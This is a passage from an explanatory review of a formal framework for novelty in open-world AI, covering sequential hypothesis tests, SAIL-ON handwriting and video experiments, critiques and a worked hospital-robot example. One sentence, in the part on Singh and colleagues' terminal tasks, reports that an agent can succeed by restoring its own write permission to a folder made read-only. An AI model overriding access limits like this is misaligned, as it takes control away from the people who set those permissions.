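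If certainty is out of reach, an agent can still give provisional answers and revise them. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) characterizes the sets of hypotheses for which some computable method makes only finitely many wrong commitments, with probability 1. This guarantee is limited because the agent may never know that it has made its last mistake.

### When the observations are random

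A random process makes few outcomes impossible. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time could still land tails a million times in a row. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore ask whether the observations are typical of a hypothesis.

The surprisal of a sequence is $-\log_2$ of its probability, and the entropy rate $H$ is the average surprisal per observation in the long run. A sequence of $t$ observations is typical if

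$$2^{-t(H+\epsilon)} \le P(x_1, \dots, x_t) \le 2^{-t(H-\epsilon)}$$

that is, if its surprisal per observation is within $\epsilon$ of $H$. For the 90 percent coin, $H$ is about 0.47 bits. A run of 100 tails has a surprisal of 3.32 bits per flip and is far too improbable. A run of 100 heads is the most probable sequence of all, but its surprisal is only 0.15 bits per flip. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ it is atypical too, because such a coin should land tails now and then.

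Two thresholds, $p$ and $q \le p$, determine the three verdicts. The first sets how typical the observations must be to verify a hypothesis, and the second sets how atypical they must be to falsify it. The signs in the published formulas are inconsistent, but the limits on $\epsilon$ are most naturally read as $-\log_2 p$ and $-\log_2 q$. In the paper's example of a fair coin with $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.6$, these limits are 0.51 and 0.74 bits.

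A fair coin is an awkward choice, because every sequence of $t$ flips has the same probability, $2^{-t}$. By the formula above, even a thousand heads in a row would be typical. Prijatelj and colleagues also describe a test that they consider equivalent, but which does not have this problem. It uses the relative entropy between the observed frequencies and the hypothesis. If $h$ is the observed share of heads, the relative entropy from a fair coin is

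$$D = 1 + h\log_2 h + (1-h)\log_2(1-h)$$

| Heads in 10 flips | $D$ in bits | Verdict on "the coin is fair" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Verified |
| 8 | 0.28 | Verified |
| 9 | 0.53 | Undetermined |
| 10 | 1 | Falsified |

Although $p$ and $q$ are supposed to be probabilities, here they work as tolerances, like the novelty thresholds of the 2021 framework, and not as error rates. With $q = 0.6$, ten flips falsify the hypothesis that a coin is fair only if all ten land the same way, which happens in 2 of 1,024 runs with a fair coin. A coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time settles at 0.28 bits, so it passes as fair however long the agent keeps flipping.

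The test also needs a warm-up period. After one flip, the observed share of heads is either 0 or 1, so $D = 1$ and the agent would reject every fair coin.

Checking whether observations are typical of each known hypothesis catches an error that ordinary Bayesian updating misses. Suppose an agent knows two kinds of coin, fair ones and ones that land heads 80 percent of the time, and considers them equally likely. It is given a coin that always lands tails. Each tail is 2.5 times as probable with the fair coin, so the agent is 97.5 percent sure that the coin is fair after four tails and almost certain after ten. But the relative entropy of the observed frequencies is then 1 bit from the fair coin and 2.32 bits from the other, so the test falsifies both hypotheses.

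### What the proofs cover

Prijatelj and colleagues show that if an agent observes strings directly and its known set is finite, it can always determine after finitely many observations whether a new string is known, provided that string is finite or unknown. If the known set is infinite and unsorted, the agent could go on ruling out candidates forever.

Their main statistical result concerns a learner that starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis in a fixed, finite set and stops when one of them reaches probability $p$. This is a form of PAC-Bayes learning, which combines prior probabilities with the goal of being probably approximately correct. They prove that the moments of the random number of observations before stopping, such as its mean and mean square, determine its whole distribution. In the coin example, an 80 percent coin provides 0.28 bits of evidence per flip on average,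 and 95 percent confidence takes 4.25 bits, so the learner needs about 15 flips.

The published proof derives the result from the moments being finite, which is not enough in general. The lognormal distribution, for example, has finite moments but shares all of them with other distributions. The result still holds for independent observations and finitely many distinct hypotheses, because the chance that the learner has not yet stopped falls exponentially.

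The result assumes that the true process is in the set and all hypotheses are computable. It covers independent observations and extends to stationary ergodic processes with finite memory. "Stationary" means that the probabilities do not change over time, and "ergodic" means that they can all be learned from a single run that is long enough.

A companion result covers novelty, where the true process is outside the set. The time until the agent has falsified every hypothesis also has finite moments, under the further condition that the new process differs from every known one by more than the tolerance. Otherwise the agent may never falsify anything, as with the 80 percent coin that passes as fair.

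Stationarity is a serious restriction, because the novelty in a SAIL-ON trial is a change partway through. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips and is then swapped for one that always lands tails. If the agent calculates frequencies over its whole history, it will need more than 10,000 tails to falsify the fair-coin hypothesis with $q = 0.6$. Ten would be enough if it started counting at the swap, but it does not know when the swap happened.

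### Detecting a misspecified set of hypotheses

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if it leaves out the true process. Exhaustive falsification detects this. Astronomers who study how galaxies cluster face a similar problem, and they typically have only one observation to compare with their simulations. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) notes that they can be confident of misspecification only if the observation is outside the range the simulator produces or has negligible probability under it. Any other observation leaves open whether the simulator is misspecified, just as seeing only the first two of 100 bits leaves open whether the hypotheses are.

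More data do not always help, because a misspecified model can pass tests of fit when different explanations produce the same data, as *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) points out. A test can also find a discrepancy that hardly affects the quantity the physicists want to measure. In the 2021 framework, that would be close to a managed novelty.

A failed test also does not show which part of the model is wrong. According to *Unknown Unknowns*, the fault may lie in the observation model or in a machine-learning component, but physicists can see only that the model as a whole does not fit. The three spaces of Boult and colleagues were meant to separate such faults. A chain of units can separate them too, but only if someone can observe the intermediate stages. If the flap's software has only the final reading of 90, falsifying "cat" and "dog" does not show whether the cause is a strange animal or a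 broken sensor.

### What the theory adds and sets aside

Compared with the 2021 framework, the main additions are the "undetermined" verdict and a way to count observations. Known hypotheses are also more flexible than a record of examples, since a rule such as $y = x^2$ covers points that nobody has observed. The drawback is that the verdict depends on which hypotheses someone has supplied, so two agents with the same experience can disagree about what is novel.

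The theory has no counterpart to regret. In CartPole, a stronger push and a new horizontal force both falsify the old model, but the theory does not show that only the horizontal force matters to a near-optimal agent. Prijatelj and colleagues also leave open how an agent should form a new hypothesis once all the old ones have failed.

The proofs also apply only to a predictor that does not affect what it observes. This excludes CartPole and most of SAIL-ON's interactive domains. An agent that acts can seek out identifying information. The robot in the corridor can distinguish a faulty sensor from a new starting cell by walking to the wall, while a passive observer can do so only if the robot happens to go there. But an agent acts differently as it learns, which changes the probabilities of what it observes even if the world's rules stay the same.

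*EvoBelief* (2026) describes a method for how agents based on large language models act and form new hypotheses. Each hypothesis has the form "if condition $C$ holds and the agent does $A$, then $Y$ will happen", so the agent can test it by bringing about $C$, doing $A$ and checking for $Y$. The agent starts with no hypotheses and forms them by comparing outcomes with its predictions. If a surprising outcome has several explanations, the agent can keep them all until later evidence distinguishes them. An untested hypothesis can justify an experiment, but the agent cannot treat it as established when acting to complete its task. For example, if the agent finds that one compound decomposes when heated above about 80°C, it does not assume the same of other compounds until it has evidence from them.

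## How SAIL-ON teams used the framework

Prijatelj and Scheirer applied the original framework twice with other SAIL-ON researchers, to handwriting in 2021 and to videos of human activities in 2022, before Prijatelj and colleagues rebuilt it around a single unit in 2025. Both papers work through most of the original framework's list, so they show what the list contributes to an experiment.

### Handwriting

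Prijatelj and colleagues built software that reads scanned lines of handwriting to transcribe the text, identify the writer and classify the overall appearance of the page. They treat a page as a world state, and the camera and feature-extraction program together as the perceptual operator. Dataset labels determine the world dissimilarity. The paper omits the agent's actions and its state recognition function because the software only outputs labels and has no state that changes from one line to the next.

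What counts as novel depends on the task:

| Task | World novelty | Cases in the tests | The software reports novelty if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | A new character, word or phrase | Crossed-out words, accented French letters | It outputs its "novel character" label |
| Writer identification | A new writer | Writers kept out of training, all French pages | No known writer is probable enough |
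| Page appearance | A new material, background or sensor | Mirror-image text, inverted colors | No known appearance is probable enough |

If a known writer copies out an ordinary English sentence on blue paper, the line is novel in the third task and familiar in the other two.

Because the agent's state is simply the predicted label, agent novelty and observation novelty coincide in this setting. Only four of the eight combinations can then occur, and they are the four possible outcomes of any detector:

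| World | Observation and agent | Framework's name | Ordinary name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Unanimous | Hit |
| Yes | No | Imperceptible and ignored | Miss |
| No | Yes | Faux | False alarm |
| No | No | No novelty | Correct rejection |

The drawback is that a miss no longer identifies a faulty part. In one test, the researchers inverted the pixel values of the letters, and the software's detection accuracy was only 33 percent. The change was present in the image, so a better detector could have found it, but the merged definition counts every missed change as imperceptible.

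A neural network does the transcription. For the other two tasks, the software uses the extreme value machine, an open-set classifier based on the same kind of statistics as the Weibull models described earlier. World regret for these two tasks is based on normalized mutual information (NMI), which ranges from 0 if the predictions carry no information about the correct labels to 1 if the predictions completely determine the labels. A low NMI therefore means high regret.

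The first experiment used an English collection and a French one. With the features that gave the highest NMI, the results were:

| Task | Correct on the task | Novelty detection accuracy | Novelty detection NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 94.9% of characters | 96.6% | 0.88 |
| Writer identification | 65.2% of lines | 87.5% | 0.67 |
| Page appearance | 78.7% of lines | 63.9% | 0.33 |

The transcription result is less impressive than it looks because the training data included some of the accented letters and crossed-out words, labeled as novel, and the score combines these with characters that were absent from training. Writer identification has a similar weakness. The training data contained French pages, all labeled as the work of an unknown writer, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize the French collection. Lee and Kang later measured this kind of error in image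 detectors.

A second experiment ran about 55,000 tests. Each was a stream of 512 to 1,024 lines that began with 50 known writers and later introduced new writers, altered letters, new pens or new backgrounds. For comparison, the researchers also tested closed-world programs that had no means of handling novelty:

| | Characters correct, familiar lines | Characters correct, novel lines | Writer correct, familiar lines | Writer correct, novel lines |
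|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world software | 82% | 62% | 72% | 22% |
| Closed-world programs | 85% | 47% | 99% | 24% |

The open-world software was much better than the closed-world program at transcribing novel lines. In writer identification, however, its first guess was far worse on familiar lines and no better on novel ones.

The results for individual changes show why it helps to separate novelty from regret. On familiar lines, the software got 82 percent of characters right and had the correct writer among its top three guesses 94 percent of the time.

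| Change | Detection accuracy | Characters correct | Writer in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted letters | 33% | 71% | 94% |
| Blue ink | 98% | 78% | 53% |
| Strong left slant | 100% | 55% | 2% |
| Noisy background | 100% | 14% | 16% |

For writer identification, inverted letters are an ignored managed novelty, since the software mostly missed them and its performance did not suffer. The software always detected the noisy background, but that did not help it read the text. The paper describes the effect of new pens on writer identification as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 94 to 53 percent for blue ink. Part of that drop may come from the detection itself, because when the software attributes a line to a new writer, it has one fewer guess for the real one.

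Prijatelj and colleagues also tested whether dissimilarity predicts detection. They described each writer's style by features such as slant, word spacing, pen pressure and character size, and measured how far each new writer was from the nearest known one. The framework's test for world novelty has the same form. They expected more distant writers to be easier to detect, but the correlation between distance and detection was only 0.12 for all the features together, which accounts for about 1.4 percent of the variation. The best single feature, pen pressure, reached 0.14. They suggest that the new writers were too alike and that the features missed essential parts of style.

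### Human activities

The 2022 paper by Prijatelj and colleagues defines separate states, dissimilarity, regret, record of experience and transition function for the world, the observations and the predictor. This structure is close to the repeated unit of the 2025 theory. The paper also introduces the term "unverifiable novelty" for a world novelty that the predictor reports even though the sensors did not capture it, for example through a lucky guess. The original framework calls this case imperceptible.

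The benchmark starts with 409 activities from a large collection of video clips and adds 309 more in ten steps. At each step, the predictor classifies the new clips, then receives the correct labels for all, half or none of that step's training clips.

Prijatelj and colleagues distinguish between two standards of novelty. Suppose a hundred clips show someone ironing hair, and nobody gives the predictor the label for that activity. All hundred are "novel to the predictor", because it never learns the label, but only the first is "novel to the evaluator", who goes by what the predictor has encountered, as the 2021 framework does. Most of the paper's results use the first standard, which suits a test of learning and keeps raccoons novel until the system has learned the class. But this makes novelty depend on what the agent has learned, which the framework's external record was meant to prevent.

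The predictors used video features that stayed fixed after the first 409 activities. All of them got worse as new activities arrived, even when they were given every label. Accuracy was a poor measure of novelty detection, since one predictor almost always answered "known" and still scored well. In the sixth step, for example, the test set has 4,892 clips of known activities and 163 of new ones, so always answering "known" would be 96.8 percent accurate. Grouping the unknown clips into separate activities was harder. Most predictors had an NMI below 0.1 on this task, and none exceeded 0.4.

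The paper also measures reaction time, as the harmonic mean of two fractions:

$$\text{reaction time} = \frac{2}{1/p + 1/q}$$

Here $p$ is the share of clips, counted from the first novel one onward, that pass before the first detection, and $q$ is the share of novel clips that have appeared by then. If $p$ is 0.25 and $q$ is 0.5, the reaction time is 2/(4 + 2), or about 0.33, and lower is better. A predictor that answers "unknown" to everything has $p = 0$ and gets a perfect score of 0. The fastest predictor in the experiment received no labels and, as Prijatelj and colleagues suggest, tended to answer "unknown".

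The only regrets they apply from the framework are world regret and the predictor's own loss. They define observation regret but state that the experiments do not use it, because it would need extra annotations about the cameras. They tested nuisance novelty by altering familiar clips in six ways, such as rotating them or inverting the colors. The framework's definition of nuisance novelty requires comparing two regrets, so this test covers it only in the common sense of irrelevant changes. Both video networks did worse on the altered clips, especially the rotated and color-inverted ones, though blur hardly affected one of the networks.

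### The 2024 book

Boult and Scheirer's edited book uses the framework as a template for its domain chapters. According to the preface, each of these chapters describes the task, defines the dissimilarity and regret operators, measurements and observations, gives types of novelty with examples, and reports experiments that test the theory's predictions. The six domains are two-dimensional CartPole, three-dimensional CartPole, image classification, handwriting, text and Monopoly. The publisher's description also lists image captioning, but the printed table of contents has a chapter on contextual and semantic novelty in text and none on image captioning.

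SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group, whose job was to develop theories of novelty for the program, wrote the book. Four of the six domain chapters share at least one author with the 2021 framework. The chapters on text and Monopoly do not, so some researchers who had not written the framework also used the template, though all of them belonged to the working group.

### Teams that used other definitions

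The same working group produced the list of eight categories that SAIL-ON used in its evaluations. In their slides, Chadwick and colleagues credit the list to teams whose leaders include Langley and three coauthors of the framework, Holder, Alspector and Abhinav Shrivastava. The program also had its own definition of novelty, which *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes as a violation of implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world.

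The military study by Chadwick and colleagues cites the framework as an attempt to unify earlier definitions, but classifies its novelties with the list. In its scenario, a jet has to destroy an ammunition store that missile launchers defend:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | A town where the jet may not fire lies near the target |
| Agents | The missiles have a longer range |
| Actions | The launchers can move |
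| Relations | A sensor sends no data |
| Interactions | A sensor sends false data |
| Rules | Everyone's weapons fire after a delay |
| Goals | The launchers hunt the jet instead of guarding the store |
| Events | An enemy jet appears midway |

The list makes it easy to think of varied tests, but it puts the two sensor faults in different categories, neither of which is about sensing. In the framework, both faults are changes to the perceptual operator. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge that some novelties fit several categories, and they assign each to the one that fits best.

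Their first tests use fixed missile ranges, but they plan to set difficulty by drawing the range from a normal distribution. Their example uses means of 50 km for easy novelties, 55 km for medium and 60 km for hard, with standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km. These levels would overlap, so an easy missile would have a longer range than a medium one about 6 percent of the time. If the agent's model has a maximum range of 50 km, as in another of their examples, half of the easy missiles would not exceed it. A dissimilarity function with a threshold would determine which draws count as novel, but the study does not specify one.

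*NovPhy*, the set of Angry Birds tasks, summarizes the framework alongside SAIL-ON's and Langley's definitions, then adopts the list of eight categories. It applies one novelty from each category to each of five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, which gives 40 types of novel task. Human players adapted better and faster than the 11 agents tested.

Its designers require every novelty to change the solution, so an agent that keeps its old solution will fail. In the framework's terms, this guarantees regret for such an agent and rules out managed novelty. They reached the condition without using a regret function. They also point out a drawback: detection becomes trivial because the agent only has to notice that its old solution has stopped working.

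Designers of agents had less need for a shared definition. Goel and colleagues describe HYDRA, an Angry Birds agent by Stern and colleagues, as a model-based system with a domain-independent planner. Muhammad and colleagues at Tufts University built an agent that uses their own definition, in which something is novel if the agent neither remembers it nor can derive it from what it knows. Their paper appeared in the same month as the AAAI paper and does not cite the framework.

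The outside evaluation of the Tufts agent shows how useful the framework's distinctions could have been. The agent never raised a false alarm, and it detected between 90 and 100 percent of new kinds of object, depending on the difficulty level, but only 64 to 68 percent of new attributes. For instance, the evaluators changed the material of the boundary walls. Muhammad and colleagues explain that the agent did not consider this a novelty because it had no expectations about what the walls were made of. The miss counted as a failure in the detection score. By the evaluators' standard, the change was a world novelty that the agent ignored, but if the walls did not affect the crafting task, it was also a managed novelty.

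### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on adaptation still tends to use its own definitions of novelty. For example, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* uses NovGrid's classification, which separates changes to objects from changes to actions and also accounts for how a change affects the best solution.

Singh and colleagues, who tested agents on altered terminal tasks, cite the framework to support the point that novelty is relative to the agent and the task. They define novelty as a break in an assumption behind a successful solution, which is closer to SAIL-ON's definition. For example, an agent may assume that it can save files to a folder, which the researchers then make read-only. The agent can still succeed by restoring its permission to write there.

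The researchers measure the adaptation gap, which is the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the changed ones. On the easiest of three sets of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent, and the average across seven models fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent. On the hardest set, the average fell from 56.2 to 39.8 percent. The researchers kept only changes that defeat a known solution, so these gaps do not show how often agents fail after ordinary software updates.

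In the framework's terms, the adaptation gap is the increase in world regret that the change causes. Every task can be solved both before and after the change, so if failure has a loss of 1, an agent's average regret over whole tasks equals its failure rate. Singh and colleagues arrived at this quantity without using the framework's operators.

To test whether diagnosis is the problem, they also ran a version of each changed task in which the instructions included a description of what had changed but no advice on how to respond. This recovered a substantial part of the lost success across the models, which suggests that finding the cause is a large part of the difficulty.

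### What the teams took from it

Teams without ties to the framework's developers mainly borrowed its terms and used them loosely. Chadwick and colleagues, for example, used "nuisance novelty" for changes too small to matter, which would usually count as managed under the framework's definitions.

The framework was more useful as a checklist, because it required the handwriting researchers to specify what counts as new in each task and to state which parts they had left out. But both applications by Prijatelj and colleagues simplified the observation side, where the framework differs most from ordinary novelty detection. The handwriting paper merged observation novelty with agent novelty, and the activity paper did not measure observation regret.

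The checklist produced few new measurements. Accuracy, edit distance and NMI already existed, and the framework only determined which of them to call regret. The dissimilarity function could have provided a new measurement, and two studies calculated values for one. In CartPole, dissimilarity did not predict how much a change would reduce the agent's performance, and in handwriting it barely predicted whether the software would detect a new writer.

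## Whether the framework can be put to work

These results partly support the criticism that the framework is too abstract to apply. That criticism combines several claims, some much stronger than others.

### The objections

Boult and colleagues concede that world novelty and world regret need an oracle. This is less damaging than it sounds, because any test of a detector needs someone who knows the right answers.

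A more serious objection is that users can get almost any verdict they like, because they choose the dissimilarity function and the threshold. This follows directly from the definitions. Let $V$ be any set of states outside the record, and suppose someone wants exactly these states to count as novel. With a threshold of 0.5, this function is enough:

$$D(w, w') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w = w' \\ 0.1 & \text{if } w \neq w' \text{ and both or neither are in } V \\ 1 & \text{if only one of them is in } V \end{cases}$$

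Every state in $V$ is 1 away from everything in the record and is therefore novel, while every other state is at most 0.1 away and is not. The function also satisfies all four rules for a distance metric, so requiring a metric would not make the framework any stricter.

This is the practical consequence of having infinitely many theories for each task. An evaluator can limit the problem by fixing the function and the threshold before the test, but the framework does not require this and has no rule for choosing them. Regret has the same problem because someone also has to choose its threshold, which is the challenge that Scheirer, a coauthor of the framework, listed. He adds that nobody can tell nuisance novelty from managed novelty unless evaluators specify what counts as known.

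The definitions are also loosely typed, meaning that the same function takes different kinds of input in different places. For example, Boult and colleagues declare agent regret as a function of an observation and an action, but apply it to a world state alone when they define managed novelty. They also write the agent's action as a function of the world state, which the agent can't access.

Most of these slips are easy to correct, but one in the preprint by Boult and colleagues matters more. The preprint's formula for observation regret calculates the loss from the world state and compares the agent's action with the best one in that world. Under this formula, letting in the ginger cat has an observation regret of 1, the same as its world regret. The two regrets could never differ, so there would be no nuisance novelty. The preprint uses the formula only for CartPole, where the two regrets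 are equal anyway, and the AAAI paper replaces the world state in the formula with the observation.

### Complexity and difficulty

Katarina Doctor of the US Naval Research Laboratory and several other SAIL-ON researchers raise a different objection in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*. They write that neither Langley's framework nor that of Boult and colleagues assesses the complexity of the domain in which a novelty occurs. They want to use such an assessment to predict how hard the novelty will be to detect, characterize and accommodate. One of them, Lawrence Holder, also coauthored Boult's framework.

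The paper's main example is an underwater robot that engineers moved from a simulator to the sea. In the simulator, each change in the sensor readings meant a real change in the robot's situation. At sea, many different readings could mean the same situation, so a system built for the simulator keeps reporting discrepancies and making new plans. The robot may then freeze, drift off course or lose contact with its operators. The engineers solved the problem by using bounding boxes to group similar readings.

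The framework can describe this failure as a stream of faux novelties, and the solution as a new observation dissimilarity that is zero within each box. But using it would not have alerted the engineers to the problem before the launch. Doctor and her coauthors think that comparing the complexity of the two domains could have.

They divide complexity into two parts. Intrinsic complexity does not depend on the agent and covers the environment and the possible ways of completing the task. An environment can be complex even when the task is simple. A self-driving car's surroundings are far more complex than a chessboard, but moving forward one yard is much easier than winning at chess. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, yet may make the task simpler by blocking wrong paths. Extrinsic complexity depends on the agent and includes its goals, its possible plans, its skills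 and how its performance is scored.

To measure complexity, they propose three properties that apply to both games and image recognition:

- Dimensionality is the size of the space, such as the number of possible states and actions or the number of features.
- Sparsity is the rarity of successful paths through a game, or the thinness of the training data.
- Heterogeneity is the variety within the domain, such as states that each allow different actions.

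The paper illustrates an agent-based measure with CartPole. A neural network learns to balance the pole under one value of gravity and then must balance it under another. The measure is the smallest number of layers the network needs to keep the pole up for 100 or 200 seconds. Better performance required more layers, especially when gravity increased. By contrast, the look-ahead agent of Boult and colleagues did just as well with a wrong value for gravity. The difficulty of a change therefore seems to depend heavily on the agent, as Holder and colleagues also concluded from SAIL-ON.

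The proposal does not yet fill the gap it identifies in the framework. It distinguishes complexity, which describes the whole space of possibilities, from difficulty, which is the challenge of one particular novelty, so a complexity score for CartPole could not show that a new horizontal force is harder to handle than a stronger push. The proposal recommends a single overall score for each domain but gives no formula for it, and it leaves open whether tasks in a more complex domain are always harder or only harder on average. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) repeats the objection to the framework and demonstrates the three kinds of measure in several case studies.

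A more direct approach is to measure how difficult each novelty is. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) does this for detection in Angry Birds, using a measure that does not depend on the agent. It compares the measured difficulty with how hard human players find the same novelties to detect. The measure is meant to keep evaluators from concluding that an agent is capable when the novelty was just easy to detect.

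### A delivery robot on a new floor

The worked example below shows which of these problems matter in practice. It specifies every item that Boult and colleagues list, using a hospital robot that encounters a new floor surface. The friction, brightness and loss values are invented.

The robot carries meal trays along corridors with vinyl floors. At each door, it has to stop before a line, and it starts to brake 50 cm ahead of it. It can approach the door at 2 meters per second or at 1, but the slower speed makes the tray late. If $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the floor and $v$ is the speed, the shortest possible stopping distance is

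$$\frac{v^2}{2 \times 9.8\,\mu}$$

On vinyl, with $\mu = 0.6$, the robot needs 34 cm at full speed.

| Item | Choice for the robot | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Task and loss | A late tray costs 1, and crossing the line costs 10 | Judgment |
| World states | Friction, brightness and material of the floor | Judgment |
| Observations and perceptual operator | A camera reads the brightness | Measurement |
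| Actions | Approach fast or slowly | Given by the robot's design |
| Transition function | The braking formula | Simulator, or measurement on a test floor |
| Agent states | "Normal" and "unknown" | Given by the robot's design |
| State recognition function | "Unknown" and slow if the brightness differs from vinyl by more than 10, otherwise "normal" and fast | Given by the robot's design |
| Experience tensor | Vinyl only, frozen when the robot enters service | Measurement, with a judgment about when to freeze it |
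| World dissimilarity | Difference in stopping distance at full speed | Judgment, then simulator |
| World threshold | 16 cm, the margin that the robot has on vinyl | Simulator |
| Observation dissimilarity | Difference in brightness | Judgment, then measurement |
| Observation threshold | 10, if 99 percent of readings on vinyl vary by less | Measurement, with a judgment about false alarms |
| World regret | Extra loss compared with the best speed for the actual floor | Simulator |
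| Observation regret | Extra loss compared with the best speed for the brightness reading | Simulator, plus the probability of each kind of floor |
| Agent regret | The robot's own estimate, from its log of late trays and crossed lines | Judgment, because the framework hardly defines it |
| Regret threshold | 2 | Judgment |

Now suppose the robot meets three new floors:

| Floor | Friction | Brightness | Stopping distance | World novelty | Observation novelty | Robot's approach | World regret |
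|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waxed vinyl | 0.2 | 50 | 102 cm | Yes | No | Fast | 9 |
| Carpet | 0.7 | 20 | 29 cm | No | Yes | Slow | 1 |
| Wet steel | 0.15 | 25 | 136 cm | Yes | Yes | Slow | 0 |

Vinyl also has a brightness of 50, and the wax is clear, so the waxed floor looks like ordinary vinyl to the camera. The robot approaches fast and crosses the line, for a loss of 10 instead of 1. The wet steel is even more slippery, but it looks different, so the robot slows down and stops in time. On carpet, the robot slows down unnecessarily and delivers the tray late.

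The need for an oracle causes little trouble here, because an evaluator can measure the friction of each test floor and an engineer can do the same after an accident. The robot itself needs a substitute. The specification suggests adding another observation, such as how much the wheels slip when the robot brakes briefly at the start of each corridor, because the waxed floor is imperceptible and better camera software would not help.

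The free choice of dissimilarity is a bigger problem. Suppose the building manager wants the robot to report new floor materials and defines world dissimilarity as 0 for the same material and 1 for a different one. The carpet is now a world novelty and the waxed vinyl is not, which reverses both of the engineer's verdicts. Both definitions are reasonable. Still, a choice need not be arbitrary, since the engineer's 16 cm threshold follows from where the robot starts to brake.

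Observation regret depends on the share of vinyl-colored floors that are waxed, which is not a separate item in the framework's list. If the share is 1 in 100, a fast approach has an expected loss of 0.1 and a slow one a loss of 1. The robot was right to go fast, its observation regret is 0, and the waxed floor is a nuisance novelty. If the share is 1 in 5, the expected loss of a fast approach is 2, so the observation regret is 1. The hospital could estimate this share from its cleaning records. For the carpet, however, the hospital would need to know how often floors with a brightness of 20 are slippery, and the robot's record contains no such floors.

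### The developers' defense

One of the three benefits Boult and colleagues claim for formalizing novelty is that it forces researchers to specify each item or deliberately leave it out. The robot example supports this. The engineer and the building manager could argue for a long time about whether the carpet is novel, but with the specification they can trace their disagreement to one line, the world dissimilarity. They would still have to decide which definition to use, though, and a good engineer might not have needed a theory of novelty to think of a slippery floor that looks normal.

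Another claimed benefit is a common language for comparing models of novelty across problems. The evidence for this is mixed, because other SAIL-ON teams used the terms loosely, and Boult and colleagues had to redefine "nuisance novelty" in their 2022 follow-up.

The most interesting claim is that the framework predicts where experiments will run into trouble, which is where the world dissimilarity and the observation dissimilarity disagree. In the robot example, the prediction holds for the two slippery floors. Wet steel differs more from vinyl in the world than wax does (102 cm compared with 68 cm), but the wax causes the accident because it looks the same as vinyl. However, this example is invented, so it is not evidence. The AAAI paper's CartPole experiment does not test the prediction, because both of its changes are novel in the world and in the observations.

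The experiments in the 2024 book by Boult and colleagues all come from the SAIL-ON working group, and no outside group seems to have published a test of this prediction. Results such as those for lookalike aircraft are consistent with it, but they do little to show that the framework adds anything, because open-set researchers already knew that unknown classes are hard to detect when they resemble known ones.

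Part of the prediction is also true almost by definition, because if a world novelty produces an ordinary observation, any agent that relies on that observation alone will struggle to detect it. Boult and colleagues do not specify whether "more difficult" refers to detection, adaptation or both. The carpet is another case of disagreement, but its only consequence is that a tray arrives late.

A better test would vary the disagreement gradually. An evaluator could add more and more dye to the wax, keeping the friction at 0.2 while moving the brightness further from that of vinyl. The framework predicts that the robot will have less trouble as the dye gets stronger. The simple robot above would pass automatically, because its software slows down whenever the brightness changes enough. The test would be informative for robots that can also learn from a skid. If they adapted to clear wax as quickly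 as to dyed wax, the prediction would fail for adaptation.

Researchers could also test the prediction about photographs whose single label names a small object by measuring how a detector's errors vary with the share of the picture the labeled object fills. They would need to include familiar objects of the same sizes, because small objects are hard to recognize even when they are not new.

### Assessments since 2024

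The developers have not treated the theory as finished. In the 2024 slides, Scheirer lists the need for better developed theories of novelty as the first open issue. Scheirer asks whether a hierarchy of novelties has any theoretical basis and whether any existing theory makes predictions that can guide the design of agents.

The last question is striking because the framework was meant to do this. In their preface to the book, Boult and Scheirer are more optimistic and suggest that a theory matched to a specific domain can give designers a better starting point. CartPole partly supports this view, since the regret calculation showed which force an agent should track. But this guidance came from simulating the changes, and designers can simulate only novelties that someone has already thought of.

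Scheirer sees one possible use for the framework, which is to connect interactive domains with perceptual ones. The framework defines dissimilarity through what an agent observes, so the same definition can apply to a robot and an image classifier. In the slides, he only hints that the two kinds of domain can be reconciled this way.

In their 2025 review of open-world AI, Holder and colleagues cite the framework among the field's new theoretical work, but they say that theoretical frameworks for understanding open-world AI still need more research. They credit the transformation language of Molineaux and colleagues as the formal framework behind SAIL-ON's categories of novelty. They also describe identifying which characteristics of domains and novelties make adaptation harder as an interesting future direction. Doctor and her coauthors had already pointed out this gap.

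The 2025 generalization by Prijatelj and colleagues answers some questions about how many observations detection takes, but it too leaves the user to choose the dissimilarity and tolerance. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions* (2025), a review of methods that reject unfamiliar inputs and learn from them, concludes that the field still lacks a unified theoretical foundation.
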